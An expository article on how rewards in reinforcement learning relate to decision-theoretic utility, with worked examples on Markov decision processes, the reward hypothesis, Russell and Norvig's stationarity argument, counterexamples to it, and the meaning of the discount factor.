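# Reward in reinforcement learning and its relation to preferences and utility

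## The standard objective: rewards at each step, added up with a discount

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by trial and error. At every time step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, and usually a reward counts for a little less the later it arrives. To teach a robot to walk, for example, researchers have given it a reward at each time step in proportion to its forward motion. For a robot in a maze, they often use a reward of −1 for every time step before it escapes, so that a faster escape gives a higher total reward.

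Decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, also represents what an agent wants with numbers, called utilities. Decision theorists assign a utility to a whole outcome and derive it from the agent's preferences between outcomes, including uncertain ones. The designer of a reinforcement learning task assigns rewards to single steps, and often chooses them simply because they seem likely to produce the right behaviour.

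### The Markov decision process and the return

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states s and a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to the next state s′;
- a reward function r(s, a, s′), which gives a number for each such step;
- a discount factor γ (gamma), usually between 0 and 1.

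"Markov" means that what comes next depends on the past only through the present state and action. This condition restricts how a task is described more than the task itself. In chess, for example, a player may castle only if the king and the rook have not yet moved. The designer therefore has to include in the state the positions of the pieces, the castling rights, and anything else the rules require a player to remember.

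For example, a workshop might have one machine, which is either in good order or worn. Each step of running it in good order gives a reward of 3 and has a 20% chance of leaving it worn. Running it while worn gives a reward of 1 per step, and it stays worn until it is repaired. A repair takes one step, gives a reward of −2 and returns the machine to good order.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, possibly with some randomness. "Never repair" is a policy, and so is "repair whenever the machine is worn". The policy and the transition probabilities together generate a history, the sequence of states and actions that the agent goes through (many authors say "trajectory"). The return of a history is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

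G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The choice of γ can decide which history comes out ahead. Compare a three-step history with rewards 0, 0, 10 and another with rewards 4, 4, 0:

| Rewards | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | 0.64 × 10 = 6.4 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6 | 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2 |

The history with the late 10 has the higher return at γ = 0.9 and the lower return at γ = 0.8, with a tie at about 0.863. The rewards are the same in both columns. Cutting the 10 to a 9 while keeping γ at 0.9 also reverses the ranking, because it lowers that history's return to about 7.3. The ranking therefore depends on both the rewards and the discount factor.

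A discount factor below 1 also keeps the return finite when the process never ends, as long as the rewards are bounded. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. The return is finite whether or not γ describes anyone's attitude to delay.

### Value and the Bellman equation

Chance plays a part in most histories, so the agent cannot simply pick the one with the highest return. It maximises the expected return instead. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards if the agent follows the policy. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, and values inherit this relation. The result is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

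V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here a is the action that the policy takes in s, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In the workshop, with γ = 0.9 and the policy of repairing whenever the machine is worn, there are two such equations:

V(good) = 3 + 0.9 × [0.8 × V(good) + 0.2 × V(worn)]

V(worn) = −2 + 0.9 × V(good)

Their solution is about 22.4 for a machine in good order and 18.1 for a worn one, compared with 17.1 and 10 under "never repair". Repairing a worn machine is therefore the better choice. The repair has the lowest reward in the process, but it leads back to the state where the agent can earn 3 per step. For a more short-sighted agent with γ = 0.5, it is better to keep running a worn machine, which is then worth 2, compared with only about 0.5 under the repair policy.

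For the best possible policy, the Bellman equation takes the maximum of its right-hand side over all actions, and any policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal. The equations can be solved by hand for a two-state workshop, but backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, so there the agent has to rely on estimates. Much of reinforcement learning consists of methods for estimating values, because the task supplies only the rewards.

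Two variants of the objective are common. In an episodic task, the process splits into separate runs, such as games, and the return can be a plain sum with γ = 1. In the average-reward version, the process never ends and the agent maximises its long-run reward per step, without a discount. For the workshop, this average is 1 under "never repair", since the machine ends up permanently worn, and about 2.17 if the agent repairs it each time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) covers all of these objectives with one formula by letting the discount factor vary from step to step. A constant factor below 1 gives the discounted return, a factor of 1 throughout gives the total or average reward, and a factor of 0 cuts off all later rewards, so it can mark the end of an episode.

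### What makes a reward temporally local

In all these versions the reward is temporally local. The reward function computes it from a single step, with no access to earlier steps beyond what the state records. The agent receives it at that step, and it enters the sum with that step's discount. A state's value is not local, because it is a forecast of all the rewards from that state onwards. UMass' *Reinforcement Learning* (2011), a set of university lecture slides, calls value "utility" and defines it as the long-term total reward from a state onwards, while reward is the short-term reward from that state. The slides begin by noting that an agent's performance depends on the entire sequence of states and actions.

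People often care about outcomes that depend on many steps. The owner of the workshop may want a reputation for delivering on time, which no single delivery can establish. In chess the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. Any nonzero reward then comes at the final move, though the decisive move may have come thirty moves earlier, and the agent has to learn which moves mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A designer could try to make it easier by adding a small reward for each captured piece. But the agent would then be rewarded for captures whether or not they helped it win, and it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

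Some aims suit this format better than others. According to the slides for Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent must be able to measure its success explicitly and "frequently during its lifespan". A walking robot can do so at every step. When people can judge success only in retrospect, someone has to decide how much each step contributed. The definition of a Markov decision process takes the reward function as given, so it contains no rule for deciding this.

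### Preferences, lotteries and utility

Decision theorists begin with a set of outcomes and a preference relation. A ≿ B means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. If B ≿ A also holds, the agent is indifferent between them, written A ∼ B. Choices seldom lead to one certain outcome, so the relation must also rank lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, so that ranking lotteries by expected utility matches the preference relation.

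*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) applies this to an agent that acts over time by treating whole trajectories as the outcomes. Each policy is then a lottery over trajectories, and preferring one policy to another means preferring its lottery. For example, an agent that starts with a machine in good order and never repairs it has, over two steps, an 80% chance of a trajectory with two good runs and a 20% chance of one in which the second run is on a worn machine.

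Classical utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill understood utility as pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists typically treat it as a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Ranking outcomes from best to worst does not provide enough information for such a measure. In the encyclopedia's example, someone is going for a long walk with a 60% chance of rain. The best outcome is to stay dry without an umbrella, the next best is to stay dry with one, and the worst is to get wet. If these outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. The better choice changes even though the ranking stays the same, because it depends on the sizes of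 the gaps between utilities. Something about the walker's preferences must therefore determine those sizes.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences between lotteries can do this, given four axioms. For all lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.
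- Continuity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, there is a probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. The other three axioms are easier to dispute than they look. Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two outcomes but not to have no view, and Bowling and colleagues suggest that justice and mercy may not be comparable. They illustrate independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. One yields an apple on heads, the other a banana on heads, and both yield chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers the apple to the banana must prefer the apple coin, however likely the chocolate is. Independence made economists sceptical of the theory at first, and it matters for reinforcement learning methods that try to avoid risk as well as raise the average return. Continuity rules out any outcome so terrible that the agent would refuse even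 the tiniest chance of it, whatever the possible gain.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a preference relation satisfies these four axioms if and only if there is a function u that assigns each lottery the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities and satisfies u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≿ B. This function is unique up to positive affine transformation, so the functions that represent the same preferences in this way are exactly those of the form a × u + b, where a is positive and b is any real number.

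With finitely many outcomes, we can construct a utility function u by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. For any outcome x in between, continuity implies that there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. We set u(x) = p. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces each lottery to a single chance of getting the best outcome. The agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

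This explains why the two sets of numbers lead to opposite advice about the umbrella. A walker with utilities 10, 5 and 0 values carrying the umbrella the same as a 50% chance of the best outcome. For a walker with utilities 8, 4 and 2, the equivalent chance is about 33%. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 40% chance of the best outcome, so the first walker should carry it and the second should leave it.

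Utility scales, like temperature scales, have an arbitrary zero and unit, so only comparisons between differences stay the same when the scale changes. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the zero and the size of a degree, but a difference that was twice another is still twice as large. Similarly, a utility of 3 means nothing by itself, and an outcome with utility 3 is not three times as good as one with utility 1.

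### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004, is the best-known statement of how rewards and goals relate. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ..." maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives, the reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits the hypothesis to Sutton and Michael Littman, and the lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) cite a web page from 2004 and a 2017 lecture by Littman as its sources. The original wording has a "cumulative sum" and no discount factor, but Bowling and colleagues interpret it as including a discount so that it covers the objectives researchers use. They also distinguish it from the bolder thesis of David Silver and colleagues (2021) that intelligence itself serves the maximisation of reward.

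Much of the field takes the hypothesis for granted, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions. Sutton and Barto are more reserved in their slides, where they ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". Whether the hypothesis holds depends on what one assumes about preferences.

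Once a designer has chosen the rewards and γ, every history has a return, and an agent that ranks lotteries by expected return satisfies all four axioms, with the return as its utility function. Deriving rewards from preferences is harder, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem treats a history as a single item with no steps inside it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that up to this point the structure of the decision process plays no role. Suppose an agent's preferences, on some choice of scale, give a two-step history a utility of 4. Without a discount, rewards of 3 and then 1 add up to 4, but so do 1 and then 3, and the history's utility gives no reason to choose between them. What fact about the agent's preferences would make one step worth 3 and the other 1?

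## What Russell and Norvig's textbook says about utility and reward

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook that more than 1,400 schools have used, Russell and Norvig (2021) derive utilities from preferences in one chapter and add up rewards in the next. These are chapter 16, "Making Simple Decisions", and chapter 17, "Making Complex Decisions", in the third edition (2010) and the US version of the fourth (2021). In the Global Edition of the fourth, they are chapters 15 and 16. If Russell and Norvig explain what the reward at a single step measures, the explanation should come at the transition between these two chapters.

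### From utilities to stipulated rewards

Chapter 16 is about single decisions. Russell and Song, in *Rational Decisions*, a set of slides for an AI course at Berkeley, introduce the same material by asking where utilities come from, how we know that they exist, and whether it makes sense to average them. The answer is a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with a slightly different list of axioms. *Sequential decision problems and MDPs*, a set of slides adapted from Russell's, lists completeness (under the name "orderability"), transitivity, continuity, substitutability and monotonicity. Substitutability allows an agent to swap two equally good prizes inside a lottery. Monotonicity means that the agent prefers a higher chance of the better prize. The slides *Making Simple Decisions* add decomposability, or "no fun in gambling", which means that only the final probabilities matter,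 not how many gambles produced them. These last three axioms take the place of the independence axiom. At this point, every utility has a meaning in terms of choices between gambles.

Chapter 17 of the third edition, *Making Complex Decisions*, covers sequences of decisions, where the utility function has to rank whole histories. Russell and Norvig put off the question of how to specify such a function and, for the time being, "simply stipulate" that the agent receives a bounded reward R(s), positive or negative, in each state s. The utility of a history is then the sum of its rewards. They write R(s) rather than r(s, a, s′), and add in a footnote that the choice makes no fundamental difference.

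Their running example is a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the run ends when it reaches one of two exits, which have rewards of +1 and −1. Every other square has a reward of −0.04. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to one side or the other 20% of the time. An agent that reaches the good exit after ten steps has a total of 1 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.6. Russell and Norvig show how the best policy changes with the reward for an ordinary square:

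| Reward for an ordinary square | Best policy |
|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 and risk slipping into the −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risks, even if this means walking into a wall many times |
| above 0 | Never leave |

The size of the reward matters, which raises the question of what −0.04 measures. Russell and Norvig comment that the agent "does not enjoy living in this environment", and that at the lowest rewards life is "painful". These comments describe the behaviour vividly, but they give no method for choosing between −0.04 and −0.1.

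A reader can work out from the example what the reward of −0.04 per step means. Taking 25 extra steps to the good exit lowers the total by 1. Swapping a certain +1 for an even chance of +1 or −1 also lowers the expected total by 1. A designer who picks −0.04 has therefore judged these two losses equally bad, perhaps without noticing. The chapter gives no procedure for deriving the reward from such a judgement.

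The grid also shows a difference between rewards and utilities. A utility scale has an arbitrary zero, so adding the same constant to the utility of every history doesn't change which policy is best. But adding 0.05 to the reward for every ordinary square raises it from −0.04 to 0.01, and the best policy is then never to leave. This happens because the constant is added at every step, so it raises the utility of longer histories more.

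### Stationary preferences

In a subsection called "Utilities over time", Russell and Norvig return to the question they put off. They borrow from multiattribute utility theory, which studies preferences between outcomes with several features, such as the cost, noise and expected deaths that come with an airport site. They treat each state in a sequence as one feature of the sequence. To get a simple formula, they need to assume that preferences about some features do not depend on others, and they consider stationarity the most natural such assumption.

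Preferences are stationary if, whenever two sequences begin with the same state, the agent ranks them in the same way as the sequences that remain once that state is removed:

[s₀, s₁, s₂, …] ≿ [s₀, s₁′, s₂′, …] if and only if [s₁, s₂, …] ≿ [s₁′, s₂′, …]

For example, if an agent with stationary preferences prefers the rewards 0, 0, 10 to 4, 4, 0, it must also prefer 7, 0, 0, 10 to 7, 4, 4, 0. A discounted sum always has this property because the new first step adds the same amount to both returns and multiplies everything after it by γ, so the order stays the same.

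A fixed deadline would break stationarity. Suppose that only the first three steps count. Putting a 7 in front then pushes the 10 past the deadline, and the comparison becomes 7, 0, 0 against 7, 4, 4, which reverses the preference. Russell and Norvig deal mainly with problems that have no deadline, but they give a different reason: the policies are simpler. With a deadline, the best action in a state can depend on how much time is left. (They also use "stationary" for a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, whatever the time. This is a separate idea.)

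They call stationarity "a fairly innocuous-looking assumption with very strong consequences". It leaves, they write, just two coherent ways to assign utilities to sequences:

- additive rewards: R(s₀) + R(s₁) + R(s₂) + …
- discounted rewards: R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Course slides based on the book state the same theorem with different counts. *Sequential decision problems and MDPs* states that there are "only two ways" to combine rewards over time, while Russell and Song, in *Markov Decision Processes*, state that there is "only one way". The two versions are equivalent because Russell and Song let γ range from 0 to 1 inclusive, and a discounted sum with γ = 1 is a plain sum, as the third edition also points out.

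A more serious difference is that the agent compares sequences of states in the third edition but sequences of rewards in the slides, where Russell and Song ask whether an agent should prefer [1, 2, 2] or [2, 3, 4], and [0, 0, 1] or [1, 0, 0].

For most of the chapter, Russell and Norvig use the discounted form, mainly because it keeps the totals of endless histories finite.

### Two uses of the word "utility"

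Besides assigning utilities to histories, Russell and Norvig use "utility" for the value of a state under an optimal policy. Russell and Song use "utility" and "value" interchangeably. Russell and Norvig write the utility of a state as U(s), to match their notation for the utility of an outcome in chapter 16. They warn that U(s) and R(s) are very different quantities, but don't similarly warn about the two kinds of utility.

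In the grid, the square just left of the good exit has a utility of 0.918, and the bottom right corner, just below the bad exit, has a utility of 0.388, though both squares have a reward of −0.04. If the agent never slipped and always moved in the direction it chose, it could walk from the corner around the bad exit and reach the good one in four moves. The corner's utility would then rise to 1 − 4 × 0.04 = 0.84, even though the agent's preferences between histories would be the same. The utility of a state in chapter 17 therefore depends on how the world works and what the agent will do next, as well as on the agent's preferences, whereas the utility of an outcome in chapter 16 reflects only those preferences.

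The shared notation is justified because, in each state, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected U(s′), as if the next state were the prize in a one-step lottery. This works for a discounted sum because the rewards already collected are the same whatever the agent does next, so they cannot affect the choice.

In *Exercise 17.4* from AIMA-exercises, which goes with the chapter, the utility of a sequence is instead the highest reward in it. Students have to show that the resulting preferences are not stationary and decide whether some utility function on states would still lead the agent to behave optimally.

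For the first part, the reward sequences 5, 1, 1 and 5, 3, 3 both have a maximum of 5, so the agent is indifferent between them. Without the first step, the maxima are 1 and 3, so the agent prefers the second sequence. Stationarity would require the same ranking in both cases.

For the second part, suppose that the agent starts in state A, with a reward of 4, or state B, with a reward of 0. Both lead to a fork, which has a reward of 0. The left branch ends in a reward of 3. The right branch ends in a reward of 5 or 0, with equal chances. The expected maximum over the whole sequence is then:

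| Start | Left branch | Right branch |
|---|---|---|
| A (reward 4) | 4 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 |
| B (reward 0) | 3 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 |

The agent should go right if it came from A and left if it came from B. But under a utility function on states, each branch of the fork has the same expected utility wherever the agent came from. The function therefore cannot rank right higher in one case and left higher in the other unless the designer changes the states.

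If each state also records the highest reward so far, m, the designer can reward the agent only for improvements, giving R(s) − m when this is positive and 0 otherwise. An agent that goes from A to the 5 then receives 4, 0 and 1, which add up to the maximum of 5. With these richer states, a sum of rewards expresses the preference exactly. The new reward for reaching the 5 is 1 or 5, depending on what came before, because it measures how much the step adds to the utility of the whole history.

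### Where the reward numbers come from

The version of the stationarity argument on the slides takes sequences of numerical rewards as given. An agent that chooses between [0, 0, 1] and [1, 0, 0] must already have some idea of what a reward of 1 means. The theorem is about how to combine rewards over time, so we can't use it to explain what they measure.

Stationarity does not fully settle how to combine the rewards either. An agent that adds up the discounted square roots of its rewards also has stationary preferences, because a first step shared by two sequences adds the same amount to both totals. At γ = 0.9, the ordinary return of the rewards 9, 0 is 9, and that of 4, 4 is 7.6. With square roots the totals are 3 and 3.8, so this agent prefers 4, 4 instead. If the square roots are its real rewards, then the original numbers were only labels for different kinds of step, and something other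 than stationarity has to determine the real rewards.

The third edition's version looks more promising, because states are not numbers. Russell and Norvig may mean that for any stationary preferences over sequences of states, some function R has a discounted sum that represents them. That would derive rewards from preferences, much as chapter 16 derives utilities. But they give no proof and no method for constructing R, whereas in chapter 16 the agent's choices between gambles determine each utility. The claim is also false without further assumptions.

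### Why stationarity does not force a discounted sum

Consider a world with three kinds of step, called 0, 1 and 2. Let r be the first step of an endless sequence, and define the utility of the sequence by

U(first, rest) = r + β(r) × U(rest), with β(0) = 0.9, β(1) = 0.5 and β(2) = 0.9.

This looks like a discounted sum, except that the discount depends on the step. For example, a step of type 1 might be a small treat that makes everything after it less enjoyable.

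These preferences are stationary. If two sequences share the first step r, their utilities are r + β(r) × U(rest) and r + β(r) × U(rest′). Since β(r) is positive, the first utility is higher exactly when U(rest) is higher than U(rest′).

We can now compare 0 and 1 as first steps. An endless run of 0s has a utility of 0, and an endless run of 2s has a utility of 20, because 20 = 2 + 0.9 × 20.

| What follows | First step 0 | First step 1 |
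|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, … | 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 |
| 0, 0, 0, … | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 |

The agent prefers to start with 0 when a run of 2s follows, and with 1 when a run of 0s follows. No discounted sum can represent both preferences, whatever the discount factor and the rewards R(0), R(1) and R(2). The rest of the sequence contributes the same amount to both options in each comparison, so it cancels out. The first preference then requires R(0) to be greater than R(1), and the second requires the reverse.

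Stationarity allows such preferences because it only compares sequences that begin with the same step. It places no condition on how an agent chooses between different first steps when the rest is the same. A discounted sum requires the extra assumption that this choice doesn't depend on the rest. The economist Tjalling Koopmans included assumptions of this kind in his axioms for discounted utility. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) simplified and generalised those axioms in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*. Some researchers would rather keep the varying discount. According to Bowling and colleagues, Silviu Pitis argued that a fixed discount cannot capture all the preferences we might consider rational.

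Chapter 17 contains another counterexample, based on the average reward per step, which Russell and Norvig mention as a way to compare endless histories. An extra step at the start does not change a long-run average, so an agent that ranks sequences by their average has stationary preferences. It is indifferent between 1, 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 0, 0, 0, …, since both average 0, but it prefers an endless run of 1s to an endless run of 0s. No discounted sum can represent both the indifference and the preference, because the first requires a 1 step and a 0 step to have equal rewards and the second requires their rewards to differ. This agent is easier to dismiss as odd than the agent with the varying discount, since nothing it does in any finite time matters to it. Every step matters to the agent with the varying discount, although distant steps matter less and less.

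Russell and Norvig's definition of stationarity also leaves out risk. It concerns preferences between sequences that the agent gets for certain, while policies produce lotteries over sequences. For example, one agent might rank lotteries by the expected return and another by the expected square root of the return. They rank all certain sequences with nonnegative rewards the same way, so both have stationary preferences over those sequences. But they differ when the choice is between a certain return of 4 and an even chance of 0 or 9. The first agent gambles, because the gamble's expected return is 4.5. The second takes the certain return, because its square root is 2 and the gamble's expected square root is only 1.5.

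*Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* treats utility as a function of an agent's accumulated reward, much as economists assign utilities to wealth. The paper points out that Russell and Norvig discuss Markov decision processes in terms of expected total cost and leave out non-linear utility functions of accumulated reward. Attitudes to risk matter most in high-stakes decisions that an agent makes only once, and the paper's examples are oil spills and spacecraft.

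### How two other textbooks handle the same step

David Poole and Alan Mackworth also cover both theories in their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. In the second edition's *Preferences and Utility*, they derive utility from axioms and define outcomes as "whatever the agent has preferences over", which could include whole histories. In *Decision Processes*, they present total, average and discounted reward as three common criteria and explain when each is useful, without appealing to stationary preferences. For example, the average reward is the same whether endless payments of $1 follow a million dollars or nothing. Their approach avoids the mistaken theorem but leaves the choice of criterion without a basis in preferences.

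Poole and Mackworth's example of a reward function shows why the numbers need a meaning. Sam decides each weekend whether to party or relax, and partying makes illness more likely. Sam estimates the rewards as 10 for partying and 7 for relaxing when healthy, and 2 and 0 when sick, because Sam always enjoys partying more but feels much better when healthy. With the example's probabilities and γ = 0.8, a healthy Sam should party. If relaxing were worth 9 instead of 7, a healthy Sam should relax. The advice depends on how much more Sam enjoys partying, but the example includes no test for whether relaxing is worth 7 or 9.

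In the third edition, Poole and Mackworth separate the two claims more clearly. In their chapter on reinforcement learning, they refer back to the results that establish utility, then credit David Silver and colleagues with the further argument that splitting utility into rewards can be a basis for intelligent action.

Sutton and Barto start from rewards rather than preferences. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, they reduce the problem of learning to reach a goal to three signals that pass between the agent and its environment: actions, states and rewards. The rewards define the agent's goal, so there is no earlier preference that they could misrepresent. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that this framework may not represent every learning problem usefully. The counterexample above does not affect their account, since they do not claim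 to derive the sum. But a designer who already knows which histories are better still has to find rewards that match.

### The best case for the book's approach

Russell and Norvig can reply that a reward is part of a performance measure, the standard by which a designer judges the agent. They use the sum of rewards in the grid as this measure and call the choice "not arbitrary", though other choices are possible. On this view, asking what −0.04 measures is like asking what a point in a game measures. The designer sets the number, and chooses well if the totals rank histories as the designer would.

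This is a reasonable account of much engineering practice, and it explains why chapter 17 can begin with a stipulation. But the same question then arises about the designer's preferences instead of the agent's. If the designer's preferences are like those in the example with 0, 1 and 2, no rewards for those three kinds of step will match them. If some rewards do match them, the designer still has to know how many extra steps are as bad as a given risk of the wrong exit.

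In the preface to the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig explain that they used to assume that human designers supply the objective. They now allow for a system that is uncertain about what people want and has to learn it. Slides by Russell and Song illustrate this with a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. The robot's estimate gives equal probability to every utility of acting between −40 and +60, so acting at once has an expected utility of 10. If the robot waits, the human will let it act only when the utility is positive, which has a 60% chance and an average utility of 30, so waiting is worth 18. In this example, as in chapter 16, utility measures the whole result of an action. A system that had to learn a reward for each step would also need to know what people's judgements reveal about a single step.

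Multiattribute utility theory offers a better defence, because it derives the numbers from preferences. Bruda (2023), a set of lecture slides, gives a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960. If the way an agent trades off any group of features never depends on the levels of the others, then, under some technical conditions, the agent's ranking of outcomes without uncertainty matches a sum with one term for each feature. In Bruda's example, −10⁴ × noise − cost − 10¹² × deaths, the coefficients mean that one death is as bad as 10¹² units of cost.

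If the features are the states in a sequence, the theorem gives one term for each step, and the term measures how the agent trades that step off against others. Stationarity then makes each step's function γ times the previous one, up to a constant. Together the two assumptions give Russell and Norvig's discounted sum. They also rule out the example with 0, 1 and 2, where the choice of first step depends on what follows.

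For lotteries, Bruda gives a weaker result. Even if preferences between lotteries over some features never depend on the levels of the others, the utility function can contain products of the terms for different features. A good second step might then be worth more after a good first step than after a bad one. A plain sum requires what Poole and Mackworth, in *Preferences and Utility*, call additive independence. Russell and Norvig's chapter 17 needs this stronger assumption because it ranks policies by the expected sum of rewards, but the only condition on preferences it states is stationarity.

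## What the discount factor says about preferences over time

If preferences are additive and stationary, each step counts γ times as much as the step before it, but these assumptions don't determine the value of γ. Designers choose it for at least four reasons, of which only impatience is a preference about time. The other three are a chance that the process ends, an interest rate, and convenience in the mathematics and in learning.

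### Four reasons to discount

An impatient agent cares less about a reward simply because it comes later. At γ = 0.9, it is indifferent between a reward of 9 now and a reward of 10 one step later, even if both are certain and it has no use for the 9 in the meantime.

A perfectly patient agent may discount in the same way if the process could end at any moment. Suppose that after each step the process continues with probability γ and otherwise stops for good, whatever the agent does. The agent adds up its rewards without a discount. It always receives r₁. It receives r₂ only if the process survives once, which has probability γ, and r₃ only if it survives twice, which has probability γ². Its expected total is therefore

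r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

This is exactly the discounted return. If the workshop has a 10% chance of closing after every step, a patient owner should maximise the return at γ = 0.9. If the chance turns out to be 5%, the owner should switch to 0.95, even though their preferences haven't changed. The derivation assumes that the chance of closing is the same at every step and that the owner cares only about the expected total. An owner who dislikes risk might give early earnings more weight than the discounted sum does.

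Interest is a reason to discount money. If the agent can save and borrow at an interest rate i per step, a payment of 1 at the next step is worth 1/(1 + i) now, so a rate of about 11% gives γ = 0.9. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, warns against confusing this with a discount on satisfaction. People can adjust their spending until an extra dollar now and that dollar plus interest later are equally attractive, but how attractive each is depends on how much they already spend at each date as well as on their impatience.

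Discounting can also be a technical aid that keeps endless sums finite and makes learning easier. Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, note that researchers rarely set γ to 1 even when they want the highest undiscounted total per episode. Algorithms that learn γ from data also often keep it below 1. A somewhat short-sighted policy is easier to learn, and it may lose little, because the agent decides again at every step and looks equally far ahead each time. A designer who discounts to make learning easier can change γ freely and should judge the resulting policy by its undiscounted total.

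A single γ can combine several of these reasons. For example, an impatience factor of 0.99 and a survival chance of 0.95 multiply to about 0.94, and the two factors can't be recovered from the product alone.

### How much depends on γ

A small change in γ can greatly change the value of a long stream of rewards. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100 at γ = 0.990 and about 111 at γ = 0.991. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) uses this 11% increase to show how hard it would be to get γ right by asking people for it.

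The meaning of γ also depends on the length of a time step. At γ = 0.99, a reward about 69 steps away has half the weight of an immediate one. That is about 69 seconds for a robot that acts once a second and about 7 seconds for one that acts ten times a second. To discount rewards at the same rate per second, the faster robot needs a γ of about 0.999, the tenth root of 0.99. With steps of one day, γ = 0.99 gives a reward a year away less than 3% of its full weight.

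### Samuelson's model

Economists usually trace the discounted sum to a 1937 article by Paul Samuelson. But according to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021), Samuelson's main aim was to measure how much utility a person gets from each level of spending. This is close to asking what the reward at a single step measures.

In Samuelson's model, a person receives a sum of money, spreads it over a period and earns interest on whatever is left. The person chooses the spending plan that maximises

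J = ∫ U(x) e^(−πt) dt,

where x is the rate of spending at time t and π is a constant discount rate. The factor e^(−π) plays the part of γ for one unit of time. The best plan satisfies U′(x) = λe^((π − i)t), where U′(x) is the utility of a little extra spending, i is the interest rate and λ is a constant. An observer who knows π and i can therefore work out U′ from how the person's spending changes over time, and then recover U.

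For example, suppose π is 0, the interest rate is 5% a year, and spending rises from 100 a year to 200 a year over ten years. Extra spending is then worth e^(−0.5), or about 61%, as much at 200 as at 100. If π were 2%, the same behaviour would imply about 74%. The observer therefore needs to know π to infer anything about U from the spending. Samuelson suggested finding the interest rate at which the person's spending would stay constant, because that interest rate equals π.

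Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise an integral of this form, since that requires satisfaction at each moment to depend only on consumption at that moment.

Fievet later raised another difficulty, based on a theorem by the economists Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein. Many pairs of a discount rate and a utility function can represent the same preferences, so γ alone does not measure an agent's impatience. For example, when choosing between single dated payments, an agent with γ = 0.9 and utility x for a payment of x ranks them exactly as an agent with γ = 0.81 and utility x² does, because squaring 0.9ᵗx gives 0.81ᵗx².

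Choices between longer sequences can distinguish the two agents. Given the payment sequences (5, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 10), the agent with γ = 0.9 has discounted totals of 9.5 and 8.1 and prefers the first. The agent with γ = 0.81 has totals of about 45 and 66 and prefers the second. Preferences can therefore determine γ, but only together with the utilities of the steps.

### Koopmans's postulates

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started from the ranking of endless consumption programmes and asked when it implies impatience. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* goes through the five postulates one by one:

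- Continuity: a small change in a programme makes only a small change in its utility.
- Sensitivity: a change in the first step alone can change the utility of the whole programme. This rules out ranking programmes by their long-run average.
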